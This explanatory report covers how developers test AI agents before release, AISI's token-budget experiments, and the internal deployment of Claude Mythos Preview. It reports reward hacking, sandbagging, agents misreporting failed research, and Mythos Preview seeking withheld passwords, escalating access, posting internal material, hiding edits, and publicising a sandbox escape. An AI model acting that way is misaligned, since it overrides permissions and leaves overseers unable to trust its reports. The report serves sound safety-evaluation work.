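# Do AI Developers Know What Their Agents Can Do Before Release?

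## What developers test before releasing an agent, and what can stay unknown

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a folder of files, to complete a task over many steps with little supervision. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sell agents that write software, fill in forms and carry out research. Before a release, the developer tests the model, has some outsiders test it too, and publishes the results in a long document called a system card. These tests answer some questions well but leave others open, because nobody can try every task and every user in advance. The open questions matter more for an agent than for a chatbot. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, says that people have less chance to step in before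 an agent's failure does harm, because the agent acts by itself.

### One model, many agents

A scaffold is the software that connects an agent's model to its tools. It gives the model its task, runs the tools the model calls, returns the results so the model can take the next step, and stores the model's notes. Changing the scaffold, the tools or the permissions can change what the agent does, even when the model stays the same.

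A model can do more without being retrained if it gets new tools, a different scaffold or broader permissions. Suppose someone asks a model to move a dentist's appointment. In a plain chat window, it can only draft a message for the person to send. With access to a calendar, it can find a free afternoon, and with a browser and the patient's login, it can book the new time. If the scaffold also restarts it every morning, it can keep looking for an earlier slot for weeks. If it has permission to edit the calendar without asking, it may delete a work meeting to make room.

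Commercial agents are built the same way. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI built ChatGPT agent by giving a model a remote browser, a terminal for running code and connections to outside data such as a user's Google Drive. Safeguards matter as much as tools. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A test result for one may not hold for the other.

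So a developer can be ignorant of four different things:

- What the system can do when someone tries competently to get it to do it, which is its capability. An agent may be able to find a security flaw in a widely used program although no tester has asked it to look.
- What the system tends to do, whether or not anyone asked, which is its propensity. An agent stuck on a task may go looking for a password that nobody gave it.
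- What the system can do once other people add tools. A customer may connect a coding agent to the controls of factory machinery.
- What people will use it for. Some buyers of a coding agent will sort their receipts with it, and a few will try to break into networks.

An agent's capability can rise while its propensity to misbehave falls. OpenAI built a test that gives a model a hard or impossible task and records how often the model goes beyond the target it has permission to touch. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, reports a rate of 48% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards (the protections that surround the model in the product on sale) and 0% for the more capable GPT-6 Astra. That is a real improvement on this test, but OpenAI designed the test after an incident had shown it what to look for, so the 0% result is weak evidence about kinds of misbehaviour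 that nobody has yet seen.

Developers largely can't test the tools that outsiders will add to an agent or the unexpected uses they will find for it. In February 2025, OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-4.5 System Card* that it was "still exploring" the model's capabilities and was eager to see uses it might not have expected.

### The usual release process

Developers start testing during training. They save copies of the model at intervals, called snapshots, and test them on exam questions, programming problems and simulated jobs that a computer can mark. These automated tests are easy to repeat, so developers can readily compare a new model with the last one. However, behaviour changes between snapshots, so results from an earlier snapshot may not apply to the model that customers use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April of that year, reports results from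 the final snapshot with its safeguards, except where noted.

Developers deliberately test a "helpful-only" version of a model, one without safeguards, because a model that refuses a dangerous request doesn't show whether it could have carried it out. The result matters for real users because attackers sometimes get past refusals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the company used a helpful-only variant to measure how well the model could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. The company also tested the ordinary model as an agent without the extra safeguards it applies in production, which showed the model's own tendency to refuse.

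Developers also use red-teaming, in which people deliberately search for harmful abilities or behaviour. Unlike a fixed test, red-teamers can follow up whatever looks promising. Their results vary a good deal. Bengio and colleagues write that the findings depend on the team's make-up and instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the model's access to tools. They warn that finding nothing does not show that the risk is low.

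Uplift trials test more narrowly whether a model helps people do something dangerous that they could not have done otherwise. The organisers give a task to people with limited expertise, let some of them use the model, and compare their work with that of people who did not use it. Anthropic ran one on virology protocols for Mythos Preview. These trials are worth running because a model's score when tested alone is a poor guide to how well a person does with its help.

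Outside checks are useful, but testers work under tight limits and much of their evidence comes from the developer. METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced agents, assesses how far Anthropic's models could speed up AI research. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks. It did not set out to verify that Anthropic had complied with its own policy thresholds, or to assess the model's alignment, meaning how far its behaviour matches what its developer intends. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on background knowledge and on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks (standard tests), answers to a questionnaire and a staff interview, and used its own tests only as a supplement. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) recorded its observations from an early snapshot on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release.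 METR did this work under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

Pre-release testing can still change the product. SecureBio, which assesses whether models could help with biological misuse, received several versions of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that, with the separate safety filters switched off, an early version rarely refused one class of hazardous request that earlier models had always refused. When switched on, the filters still blocked those requests. SecureBio reported the problem within days, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The public release followed on 17 November.

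Before release, the developer's own staff have usually begun to use the model for real work. This internal deployment produces evidence that tests cannot, because the tasks are long and untidy and the consequences are real. For the same reasons, it is also risky. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers both a review before internal deployment and the monitoring of use inside the company. Staff are also not typical users, since they know a great deal about AI and few of them are trying to use the model for fraud.

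To decide whether to release a model, managers compare the evidence with thresholds in the company's safety policy. They can release the model to everyone, add safeguards, restrict access or hold it back. Anthropic decided to treat Opus 5.5 as capable of helping with known chemical and biological weapons but not with new ones, and released it with the expanded biological safeguards already used on earlier models. Managers must judge how much risk is acceptable, and Bengio and colleagues found no established way for anyone else to validate that judgment before release.

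The developer then reports all this to the public in a system card, which it writes itself, choosing most of the contents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has chapters on attempts to get around the safeguards, false statements, alignment, and how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning. It also includes evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research. After release, the company collects complaints, watches for misuse, issues updates, and learns from users some of what the tests missed.

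### Why a score is usually a lower bound

An agent that completes a task without cheating can do that task, but a failure tells the tester only that this attempt failed. The scaffold may have cut off half the instructions. The model may have refused, submitted an answer without checking it despite having time left, or lacked a tool that a customer would have given it. Testers try to remove such obstacles by rewriting prompts, repairing tools, allowing more computing or training the model further, a process they call elicitation.

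An agent's success rate on a task depends on its set-up, meaning the prompt, scaffold, tools and amount of computing it is given. Its capability on that task is the highest success rate it would reach under any set-up that a competent person might try. Testers try only a few of these set-ups, so their best score is a lower bound on the agent's capability. They don't know how far the true figure is above that score, if at all, because finding out would require testing the remaining set-ups.

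Tests can also be too easy to establish the upper limit of a model's abilities. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on what the model could do. METR could not establish that bound, and Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved before. METR still judged the model unlikely to be able to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, because it had seen the model misread subtle instructions and make poor choices in open-ended research, and because the results fitted the general trend. That judgment is reasonable, but METR said a more confident one would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

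Tests of a model's propensities have a similar problem. *AI governance challenges part 1*, an explainer from the European think tank CFG, gives the example of a hundred tests designed to catch a model lying. One lie is strong evidence that the model can lie, but a hundred honest answers prove only that it did not lie in those hundred situations. If the tests are independent and resemble real conversations, one can also be 95% confident that the model lies less than about 3% of the time. That is still a high limit for a product with millions of users. A model that lies once in a thousand conversations would pass all hundred tests about 90% of the time, and would then lie about a thousand times in every million conversations.

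The standard example of an ability discovered after release dates from 2022. Early that year, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google found that large language models solved many more word problems when the prompt included a few examples with the working written out. A few months later, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), replaced the examples with the sentence "Let's think step by step". On one set of school arithmetic problems, this raised the accuracy of a GPT-3 model that OpenAI was already selling from 17.7% to 78.7%, with no change to the model itself. A tester using an ordinary prompt would have reported less than a quarter of the accuracy it could reach, and would have had no obvious reason to doubt the figure. Developers have since trained models to reason in steps without being told, so testers would no longer miss this particular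 ability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the general point, in a remark that CFG quotes, that a developer has to put a model in front of a million people "before you discover some of the things that it can do".

### How a score can be too high

Some successes are not genuine, though all of the above assumes they are. One cause is contamination, where the test questions or their answers were in the training data, so the model recalls an answer it appears to have worked out. Bengio and colleagues report that most developers neither track nor disclose contamination. Using private test questions helps, as long as they don't leak.

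Cheating is a second way an agent can earn a false score. For example, an agent asked to repair a program, and scored on whether the program passes a set of checks, may rewrite the checks. Researchers call this reward hacking. The score then overstates how well the agent repairs programs, though the cheating does give some evidence of its propensities and its skill at finding loopholes. The final score doesn't show that the agent cheated, so careful testers read the trajectory, the full record of the agent's reasoning, actions and tool results.

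Comparing a model's scores on the old and new versions of a test can also help show whether shortcuts raised the old score. SecureBio gave GPT-6.2 Astra the original version of a virology exam and an updated version that is harder to pass by shortcuts, and the model scored about the same on each. If the two versions are otherwise equally hard, shortcuts probably did little to raise the original score.

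### The gap between tests and real use

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how AI systems perform in tests before release and how useful or dangerous they are in practice. Their evidence dates from before December 2025, so their figures for what agents can do are out of date, but the reasons they give for the gap do not depend on those figures.

Many tests do not measure the ability they are named for. A multiple-choice medical exam, for example, may reward skill at spotting the likely option. In experiments, models have also performed worse when evaluated than at other times, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, may behave differently during the test.

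Even a sound test may fail to predict behaviour in use. In one study that the report cites, researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable originals, so a developer who looked only at benchmarks would have missed the problem. Another study examined more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting and found that models with strong scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers.

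Much of the report's evidence on usefulness suggests that tests make agents look more useful than they are. In one example, an agent wrote working code, but people had to put considerable effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. This is compatible with the argument that scores are lower bounds, because usefulness and danger have different requirements. An employer needs an agent to get the whole job right nearly every time, including the parts that no test grades, while a patient attacker may need it to succeed only once. The same score can therefore overstate how much work an agent will save and understate how much damage it could help someone do.

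Finally, nobody can list in advance every way a system might fail. Developers had trained some models to refuse harmful requests, but researchers got past that training just by putting a request in the past tense.

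## The UK AI Security Institute's tests with larger computing budgets

The amount of computing an agent may use is the easiest part of its set-up for a tester to change. Testers usually limit it with a token budget, a cap on how much text the model may read and write during one task. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Because reading counts toward the budget, an agent that rereads its notes at every step uses tokens much faster than it writes new text, and a long task can take millions. When the tokens run out, the attempt ends and the tester records a failure, even if the agent was close to finishing.

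In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much this cap affects results. Earlier work with the security company Irregular, described in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, had found that testers need large token budgets to see what recent models can do in cybersecurity. AISI then tested whether the same was true of software, mathematics and medicine.

### How the tests worked

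*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks using the same simple scaffold. It also includes results AISI had already collected on two cybersecurity tests, where the newest model was Claude Mythos Preview.

| Benchmark | Tasks used | Largest budget per attempt (tokens) | Usual published budget (tokens) | Average gain beyond the usual budget |
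|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.0 | 86 jobs at a computer's command line | 10 million | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 changes to real software | 30 million | 0.5 to 16 million | 0.3 points |
| FrontierMath | 12 hard mathematics problems | 10 million | 1 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 expert questions from many subjects | 5 million | 64,000 | 11.9 points |
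| HealthBench Hard | 100 health conversations, marked against doctors' criteria | 10 million | 16,000 | 0.3 points |
| AISI cyber challenges | 71 short hacking exercises | 50 million | – | – |
| The Last Ones | One simulated attack on a company network, in 32 steps | 100 million | – | – |

Where the usual budget is a range, the gain in the last column starts from the top of it.

On the five main benchmarks, each model made ten attempts at every task and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In five of those attempts, the software showed the model after each answer whether it was right, and in the other five it showed only that the answer had been saved. When the record of a model's work grew past 130,000 tokens, the model summarized the earlier part and continued from the summary, a technique called compaction.

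The team did not need a separate run for each budget. For every attempt, they noted how many tokens the model had used when it first gave a correct answer. The score at a budget of *t* tokens is then

score(*t*) = attempts that had succeeded by *t* tokens ÷ all attempts.

Suppose a model makes five attempts. Three succeed, after 1 million, 4 million and 20 million tokens, and two fail. The model's score is 20% at a budget of 1 million tokens, 40% at 4 million and 60% at 20 million. AISI calls the line that plots score against budget a capability curve.

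A curve built this way can never fall, because an attempt keeps its credit even if the model later replaces a right answer with a wrong one. McFadyen and colleagues checked how much this mattered by scoring only the first or last answer in the attempts without feedback. Success rates dropped on most benchmarks, and most sharply on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. The curves therefore show what an agent can achieve when something outside it can recognise success. An attacker usually has such a check, because a break-in either works or doesn't, but a patient asking about a rash does not.

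### Results at larger budgets

According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which summarises the research and adds further analysis, the models solved about 8% of the cyber challenges only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some of these took up to 50 million. Because 8% of this set is about six tasks, the exact percentage means little. But a tester who stopped at a few million tokens would have recorded all of them as tasks the models couldn't do.

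Longer attacks gave a similar result. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 on two simulated networks. Each tenfold increase in computing improved performance by roughly the same amount, and the researchers saw no levelling off. On The Last Ones, however, the later study found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low score and Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the steps.

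AISI reports that performance on the two software benchmarks improved by about 25% when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The gains in the table are only 1.3 and 0.3 points, mostly because they are measured from the most generous limits in published tests, 7.3 million and 16 million tokens. On TerminalBench, the most generous limit is more than three hours, while the median task has a limit of 15 minutes. Testers who stop at 1 million tokens can therefore miss a good deal, even though extending the longest runs adds little.

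Larger budgets hardly raised scores on HealthBench. Every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and extending the budget more than 600-fold added about a third of a point. AISI's explanation is that more computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running the code it has written. The models had no such way to check their health advice, and they had no tools in this test. McFadyen and colleagues say the models may have lacked the knowledge, but the automated marker or the scaffold could also have held the scores down.

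Newer models got more from large budgets than older ones did. They solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently, though they did not always use fewer tokens. But on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, newer models did worse than their predecessors.

This pattern affects estimates of how fast AI is advancing. AISI tracks cyber ability with a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the most capable models, the estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The second figure is partly extrapolation, because AISI had earlier listed the longest task in its cyber suite as 12 hours, and the newest models, including Mythos Preview, were already completing the longest tasks nearly every time. The estimate for one recent model showed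 a similar but smaller increase, from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

Among models from the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. If the horizon doubled every eight months at the small budget, it would double every five months at the larger one. A government that plans from small-budget scores could misjudge how capable agents are now and how quickly they will improve.

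### One long attempt or many short ones

A tester with 10 million tokens can give them all to one attempt or divide them among ten. One long attempt lets the agent explore, notice its mistakes and fix them, while several short ones let it start over when it has taken a wrong approach.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

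1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

The expression (1 − *p*)^*k* is the chance that all *k* attempts fail. For an agent that succeeds 10% of the time, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. An attacker who can try ten times, and who loses nothing by failing, has a much better chance of success than the 10% in a test report suggests.

The formula applies to one task at a time, so applying it to a benchmark average can give a badly wrong answer. If an agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, its average is 50%. The formula would predict a 99.9% success rate after ten attempts, but the true rate would still be 50%. Repeated attempts may also fail for a shared reason, such as a missing tool, and then more attempts don't help.

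Dividing a fixed budget also lowers *p*, because each attempt is shorter. If one attempt with 10 million tokens succeeds 40% of the time, ten attempts with 1 million each will match it if each one succeeds about 5% of the time, since 1 − 0.95^10 is also about 40%. If the task can't be done in under 2 million tokens, all ten will fail.

McFadyen and colleagues made this comparison with real runs. At the largest budgets, splitting one long attempt into ten short ones raised the average success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, the gain was only about 3 points and appeared only near the top of the budget range, because short attempts on these benchmarks ended before the model had made much progress. Newer models gained less from the split, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than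 with one long one.

Extra computing helped on HealthBench in a limited sense. Letting the model write for longer did not improve its results, but drawing ten answers and counting only the best one did, which in practice requires someone to know which answer is best.

### Why a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks

AISI also compared the number of tokens a task requires with the time it takes a skilled person, using 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber challenges. For each task, the researchers used the successful run with the fewest tokens, from any model, to minimize distortion from wasted effort.

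The relationship is a power law:

tokens needed = *a* × (human time)^*b*

Here *a* sets the general level of token use and *b* sets how fast it grows with task length. AISI's estimates of *b* run from about 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long requires ten times as many tokens if *b* is 1.0, and about five times as many if *b* is 0.7, since 10^0.7 is roughly 5.

If an agent needs 2 million tokens for a one-hour task, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would need between about 0.3 million and 0.6 million for a ten-minute task and between 10 million and 20 million for a ten-hour task. Under a cap of 2.5 million, it could make a full attempt at the two shorter tasks but no real attempt at the longest. If it succeeded on the short tasks and failed the long one, its scores would look the same as those of an agent that cannot manage long tasks. AISI's own example is The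 Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

But the cap is only part of the explanation. If tokens were the only limit, raising the budget 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million, would let agents complete tasks at least 20 times as long, or about 70 times as long with *b* at 0.7. AISI's estimated horizon rose only about sevenfold. The comparison is rough, because the power law describes the fewest tokens used in a successful attempt, while the horizon requires success 80% of the time. Still, the shortfall suggests that agents with enough tokens often fail on long tasks for other reasons, such as an early mistake that they never detect.

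*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found similar results when it compared models with the fastest human solvers on a public collection of mathematics and programming problems. Most of the fitted exponents were again below 1, so the number of tokens needed for a correct answer grew more slowly than human time. However, the models' chance of success fell steeply, dropping to 50% on problems that took people only a few hours. On those problems, reliability limited the models more than the number of tokens needed for a success.

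The power law is based only on tasks that some agent solved, so it leaves out long tasks that would have needed more tokens than any agent was allowed, and the true exponent may be higher. The data also scatter widely around the line. AISI adds a rule of thumb that minute-long tasks need thousands of tokens, hour-long tasks millions and week-long tasks billions. Those round numbers rise faster than an exponent of 1 or less would allow, so they are at best a rough guide to scale.

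### Other ways to draw out an ability

The effect of a token budget depends on the rest of the scaffold. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compared two scaffolds on TerminalBench tasks, OpenAI's Codex and the plainer Terminus-2. With the standard time limit, OpenAI's models scored much higher with Codex. Most of the difference disappeared when the models had more time, so Codex had mainly made them faster. A tester who saw only the standard scores might have concluded that one agent could do things the other couldn't.

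A better scaffold can raise a score while using fewer tokens. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a change to the official scaffold for one of the ARC series of abstract reasoning tests. That scaffold had discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped its older actions too. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the old actions raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. Increasing the budget would not have revealed that the scaffold was discarding this information.

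Early measurements suggested that testers had less to gain. In 2024 METR ran versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, allowing 500,000 tokens per task. The raw model, before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, succeeded 5% of the time. OpenAI's further training raised that to 30%. METR then added better prompts and tools, and had a second model choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. This raised the rate to 38%, a gain small enough to be due to chance. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard for outsiders to dramatically improve a competently trained model.

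Those agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, while AISI's 2026 models were still improving on TerminalBench at 20 times that budget. METR's result was reasonable for GPT-4, but testers can't assume it holds for models that make better use of long runs.

A larger budget also doesn't help if the agent stops before using it. When McFadyen and colleagues gave models no feedback, at least 92% of attempts on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench ended with tokens left because the model kept giving the same answer. In June 2026, another group of researchers looked for ways to keep an agent going. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write instructions that would make another model's poems score well with a hidden judge, and they limited how many poems it could have scored. When they told the agent to work harder, it still declared in 13 of 15 runs that nothing more would help, with over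 half its allowance left on average.

Two other changes together roughly doubled the agent's results at every budget. The researchers told the agent that high scores were possible and gave it general advice on searching. Each time it submitted, they also replaced it with a fresh copy that received a summary and the saved files. Pleasing a judge of poems is a narrow task, and the gain may not be as large on other tasks. But the model and its budget were the same with and without these changes, so a tester using the ordinary scaffold would have reported about half of what the agent could do.

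None of these experiments shows how much ability remained hidden. Researchers can get around this by hiding an ability on purpose. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) used models trained to show certain skills only when the prompt contained a password, and to look incompetent otherwise. Since the researchers knew how well a model performed with the password, they could measure how much of that performance each method recovered. Further training on a small number of good examples was often enough to recover it. Recovery was less reliable when the researchers had no examples and could only reward good answers.

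*The Elicitation Game* made the test harder by hiding the skills with a new training method that better resists attempts to recover them. On multiple-choice questions, prompting alone still recovered the hidden ability, but steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity as it runs, did not. On a programming task, only further training worked. Outside testers often can prompt a model but cannot retrain it, so their failure to find a skill is weaker evidence that the skill is absent than the same failure by a developer who has also tried training. However, these skills were hidden on purpose, and abilities that stay hidden by accident may be easier or harder to find.

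### Scores that overstate ability

More tokens and more attempts also give an agent more chances to cheat. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that the result depended heavily on how it counted attempts to cheat. METR detected more such attempts by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. The model sometimes exploited flaws in the test to learn what the hidden checks contained. Counting these runs as failures may understate the model's skill, because it might have solved some of the tasks without cheating.

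Even honest scores can mislead, because benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark. The Remote Labor Index instead uses real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges decide whether the agent's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a success rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index began, but more than four projects in five still fall below the standard a client would accept. Some of this fast progress is probably due to the better scaffolds that came with the newer models.

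Newer models have not closed the gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

The difference matters most for safety in AI research, since an AI that could do this research by itself might speed up its own development. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions.

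*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test with a more exact target. Agents had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The published method trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, had never seen it. Each had 3,000 hours of specialised chip time and no internet access.

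Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human method's gain. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of it, but its technique made training much slower. After Epoch adjusted for the slowdown and excluded gains that came from breaking the rules, the figure was 15%. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both models nevertheless reported success. They had repeated nearly identical training runs until one happened to score better, and their recorded reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A developer who relied on an agent's report would have believed the agent could do research that it had failed to do.

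The test covered only one human discovery, so it can't establish a general rate of failure. Two newer models did better, but their training data probably included the human method, and they still did not match it. The result does show that a large computing budget won't always uncover a hidden ability. These agents had thousands of dollars' worth of computing and used some of it to produce misleading evidence.

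### What a developer could report, and at what cost

A developer could publish the capability curve instead of a single score. Readers could then look up the budget closest to the use they care about, whether that is a person spending a few dollars or a criminal group or government spending far more.

McFadyen and colleagues also measure the slope at the right end of the curve. They take the gain from the last doubling of the budget and convert it into points per tenfold increase. If a score rises from 60% to 63% in the last doubling, the slope is 3 ÷ log₁₀(2), or about 10 points per tenfold increase. They treat a slope under 1 point as levelling off. A slope of 10 points means the score was still climbing and the test stopped too soon.

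For readers to interpret the curve, the developer would need to describe the scaffold, the number of attempts, whether the agent was told if its answers were right, and how the testers counted cheating. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, adds the cost per solved task, which lets readers compare an agent with a human expert or estimate what an attacker would pay.

Few publications report this much detail. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources of benchmark results, including system cards and leaderboards, and found that 69% gave no token limit and more than half did not state how many times the model tried each task. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found that only about a fifth of the full-text academic articles it checked on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was switched on, and it proposes a 13-item checklist for authors.

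A large developer can afford the computing for a curve. McFadyen and colleagues list limits of $60 and 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI's cyber challenges, and about $80 and 100 million tokens per attempt at The Last Ones. Five attempts at each of 71 challenges would therefore cost at most about $21,000 per model, and less in practice, because an attempt can end as soon as the agent succeeds. Testers can also use the same long runs to score every smaller budget, as long as they don't tell the agent its limit, because an agent told it had only a million tokens might pace itself differently.

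Testing costs rise quickly for the longest tasks. In one test AISI cites, a model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild an existing program, which would take an engineer weeks. At the prices above, one such attempt would cost roughly $1,000, and a benchmark needs many attempts at many tasks. Time may be scarcer than money, since outside testers sometimes have only days with a model before its release. AISI is trying to forecast high-budget results from lower-budget runs and to define a "minimum informative budget" beyond which a model stops solving new tasks, but neither method is ready.

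Even a full curve shows results only for the scaffolds and techniques available on the day of the test. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* argues that a larger, more skilled team of testers can reasonably stand in for a lone attacker, but not for every researcher who may later find a better technique. It recommends repeating the tests as techniques improve and responding if the results become dangerous. That works only while the model stays on the developer's own servers, because the developer can no longer restrict the model once someone has stolen it or the developer has published it for download.

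## Claude Mythos Preview: hacking ability found before release, risky behaviour found in internal use

A larger computing budget doesn't help when the test is too easy. By early 2026, Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, was scoring near the maximum on almost all of the company's security tests, so staff could not tell from the scores how far it had advanced beyond earlier models. They learned what it could do by having it search real software for flaws, and the results led Anthropic to keep it from the general public. Staff learned less from testing about how the model would behave. Anthropic checked its behaviour for a day before staff began using it widely, and the most worrying behaviour appeared in the weeks that followed.

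### Signs during training

Anthropic saw early signs during training that the model would be unusually capable. Training also gave staff their first large body of evidence about its behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and software rewards successful attempts. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand records of these attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, summarised them and rated how worrying each one was, and researchers read a selection.

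In about 0.05% of attempts, the model tried to get around network restrictions to download data that would shorten its task, and in about 0.01% it succeeded. In about 0.2%, it gave itself more access to the computer than the task allowed, and telling it not to did not always prevent this. A single user might never see something that happens once in 10,000 attempts, but a company running agents all day soon would.

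In every case researchers examined, the model used the internet access only to finish its task. They treated the behaviour as reward hacking and did not know whether it would carry over to real work. The percentages cover much of the training process, which continued after staff began using early versions, so Anthropic probably did not have all of this evidence when it first decided to let staff use the model.

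### The 24-hour review

With earlier models, Anthropic let staff use a snapshot as soon as it passed the tests run during training. These snapshots could act inside the company's coding tools, including in "auto mode", where software instead of a person approves or blocks the agent's actions. Anthropic worried that a model as capable as Mythos Preview could damage the company's systems if it were misaligned, so it added a 24-hour review. During the review, only a small group of testers could use the model, and it could not act inside the coding tools.

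Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability, which is the study of a model's internal workings, ran about a dozen checks in parallel. They included:

- simulated tasks in which another model looked for bad behaviour, with a variant that suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test;
- tests of whether it could get around safeguards, for instance by doing a hidden task without a monitor noticing;
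- checks for deliberate underperformance on tests of dangerous abilities;
- a measure of how much it could work out without writing its reasoning down;
- a replay of a week of real coding requests from staff, with monitors reading the results;
- attempts by security specialists to get it to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) or Anthropic's most sensitive cryptographic keys.

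The reviewers found no sign that the model consistently pursued its own goals. It refused to help steal the weights or keys even under pressure, and once told the user about malicious instructions placed in its prompt. But the reviewers also found that it was better than its predecessor at finishing hidden tasks unnoticed, and that it sometimes misrepresented its work by reporting steps it had not carried out or knowingly submitting wrong mathematical proofs. They recommended going ahead, research leaders agreed, and staff began using the model on 24 February.

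Anthropic later concluded that the review had missed the most concerning behaviour, which emerged only in monitored use. It gives three reasons. First, the model that runs the simulated tasks has trouble faking very long working sessions, and many of the worst behaviours are so rare that testers need many sessions to see them. Second, a small group of testers can't reproduce the variety of work that a whole company gives an agent. Third, the reviewers had only 24 hours, so they concentrated on the most blatant failures.

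Even a large audit can miss a rare fault. The full version of Anthropic's automated audit has 2,300 simulated sessions. If a behaviour occurred in one session in 10,000, the audit would have about a 21% chance of containing at least one example. Auditors improve these odds by choosing situations likely to provoke misbehaviour, but they have to guess which situations those are.

So on 24 February Anthropic knew that the model sometimes broke rules during training, and it had seen no evidence of a hidden agenda. It did not know what the model would do in long sessions on networked computers that held real passwords. The company admits it was "not aware of the level of risk" when it first let staff use these versions.

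### What happened in internal use

Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving early versions of the model. Typically, the model went past a limit while trying to finish an assigned task. It searched for passwords and keys that staff had chosen not to give it, and edited files it had no permission to edit. It also posted internal technical material on a public website against the user's wishes. When a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation, it stopped similar evaluations that other people were running, despite specific warnings to be careful. In rare cases it tried to hide what it had done, once by keeping its changes out of the project's edit history.

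In another incident, during a test, a simulated user told the model to try to break out of a sealed-off computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites, which nobody had asked it to do. The computer was separate from the system that held the model's weights, so the model had not escaped from Anthropic's control.

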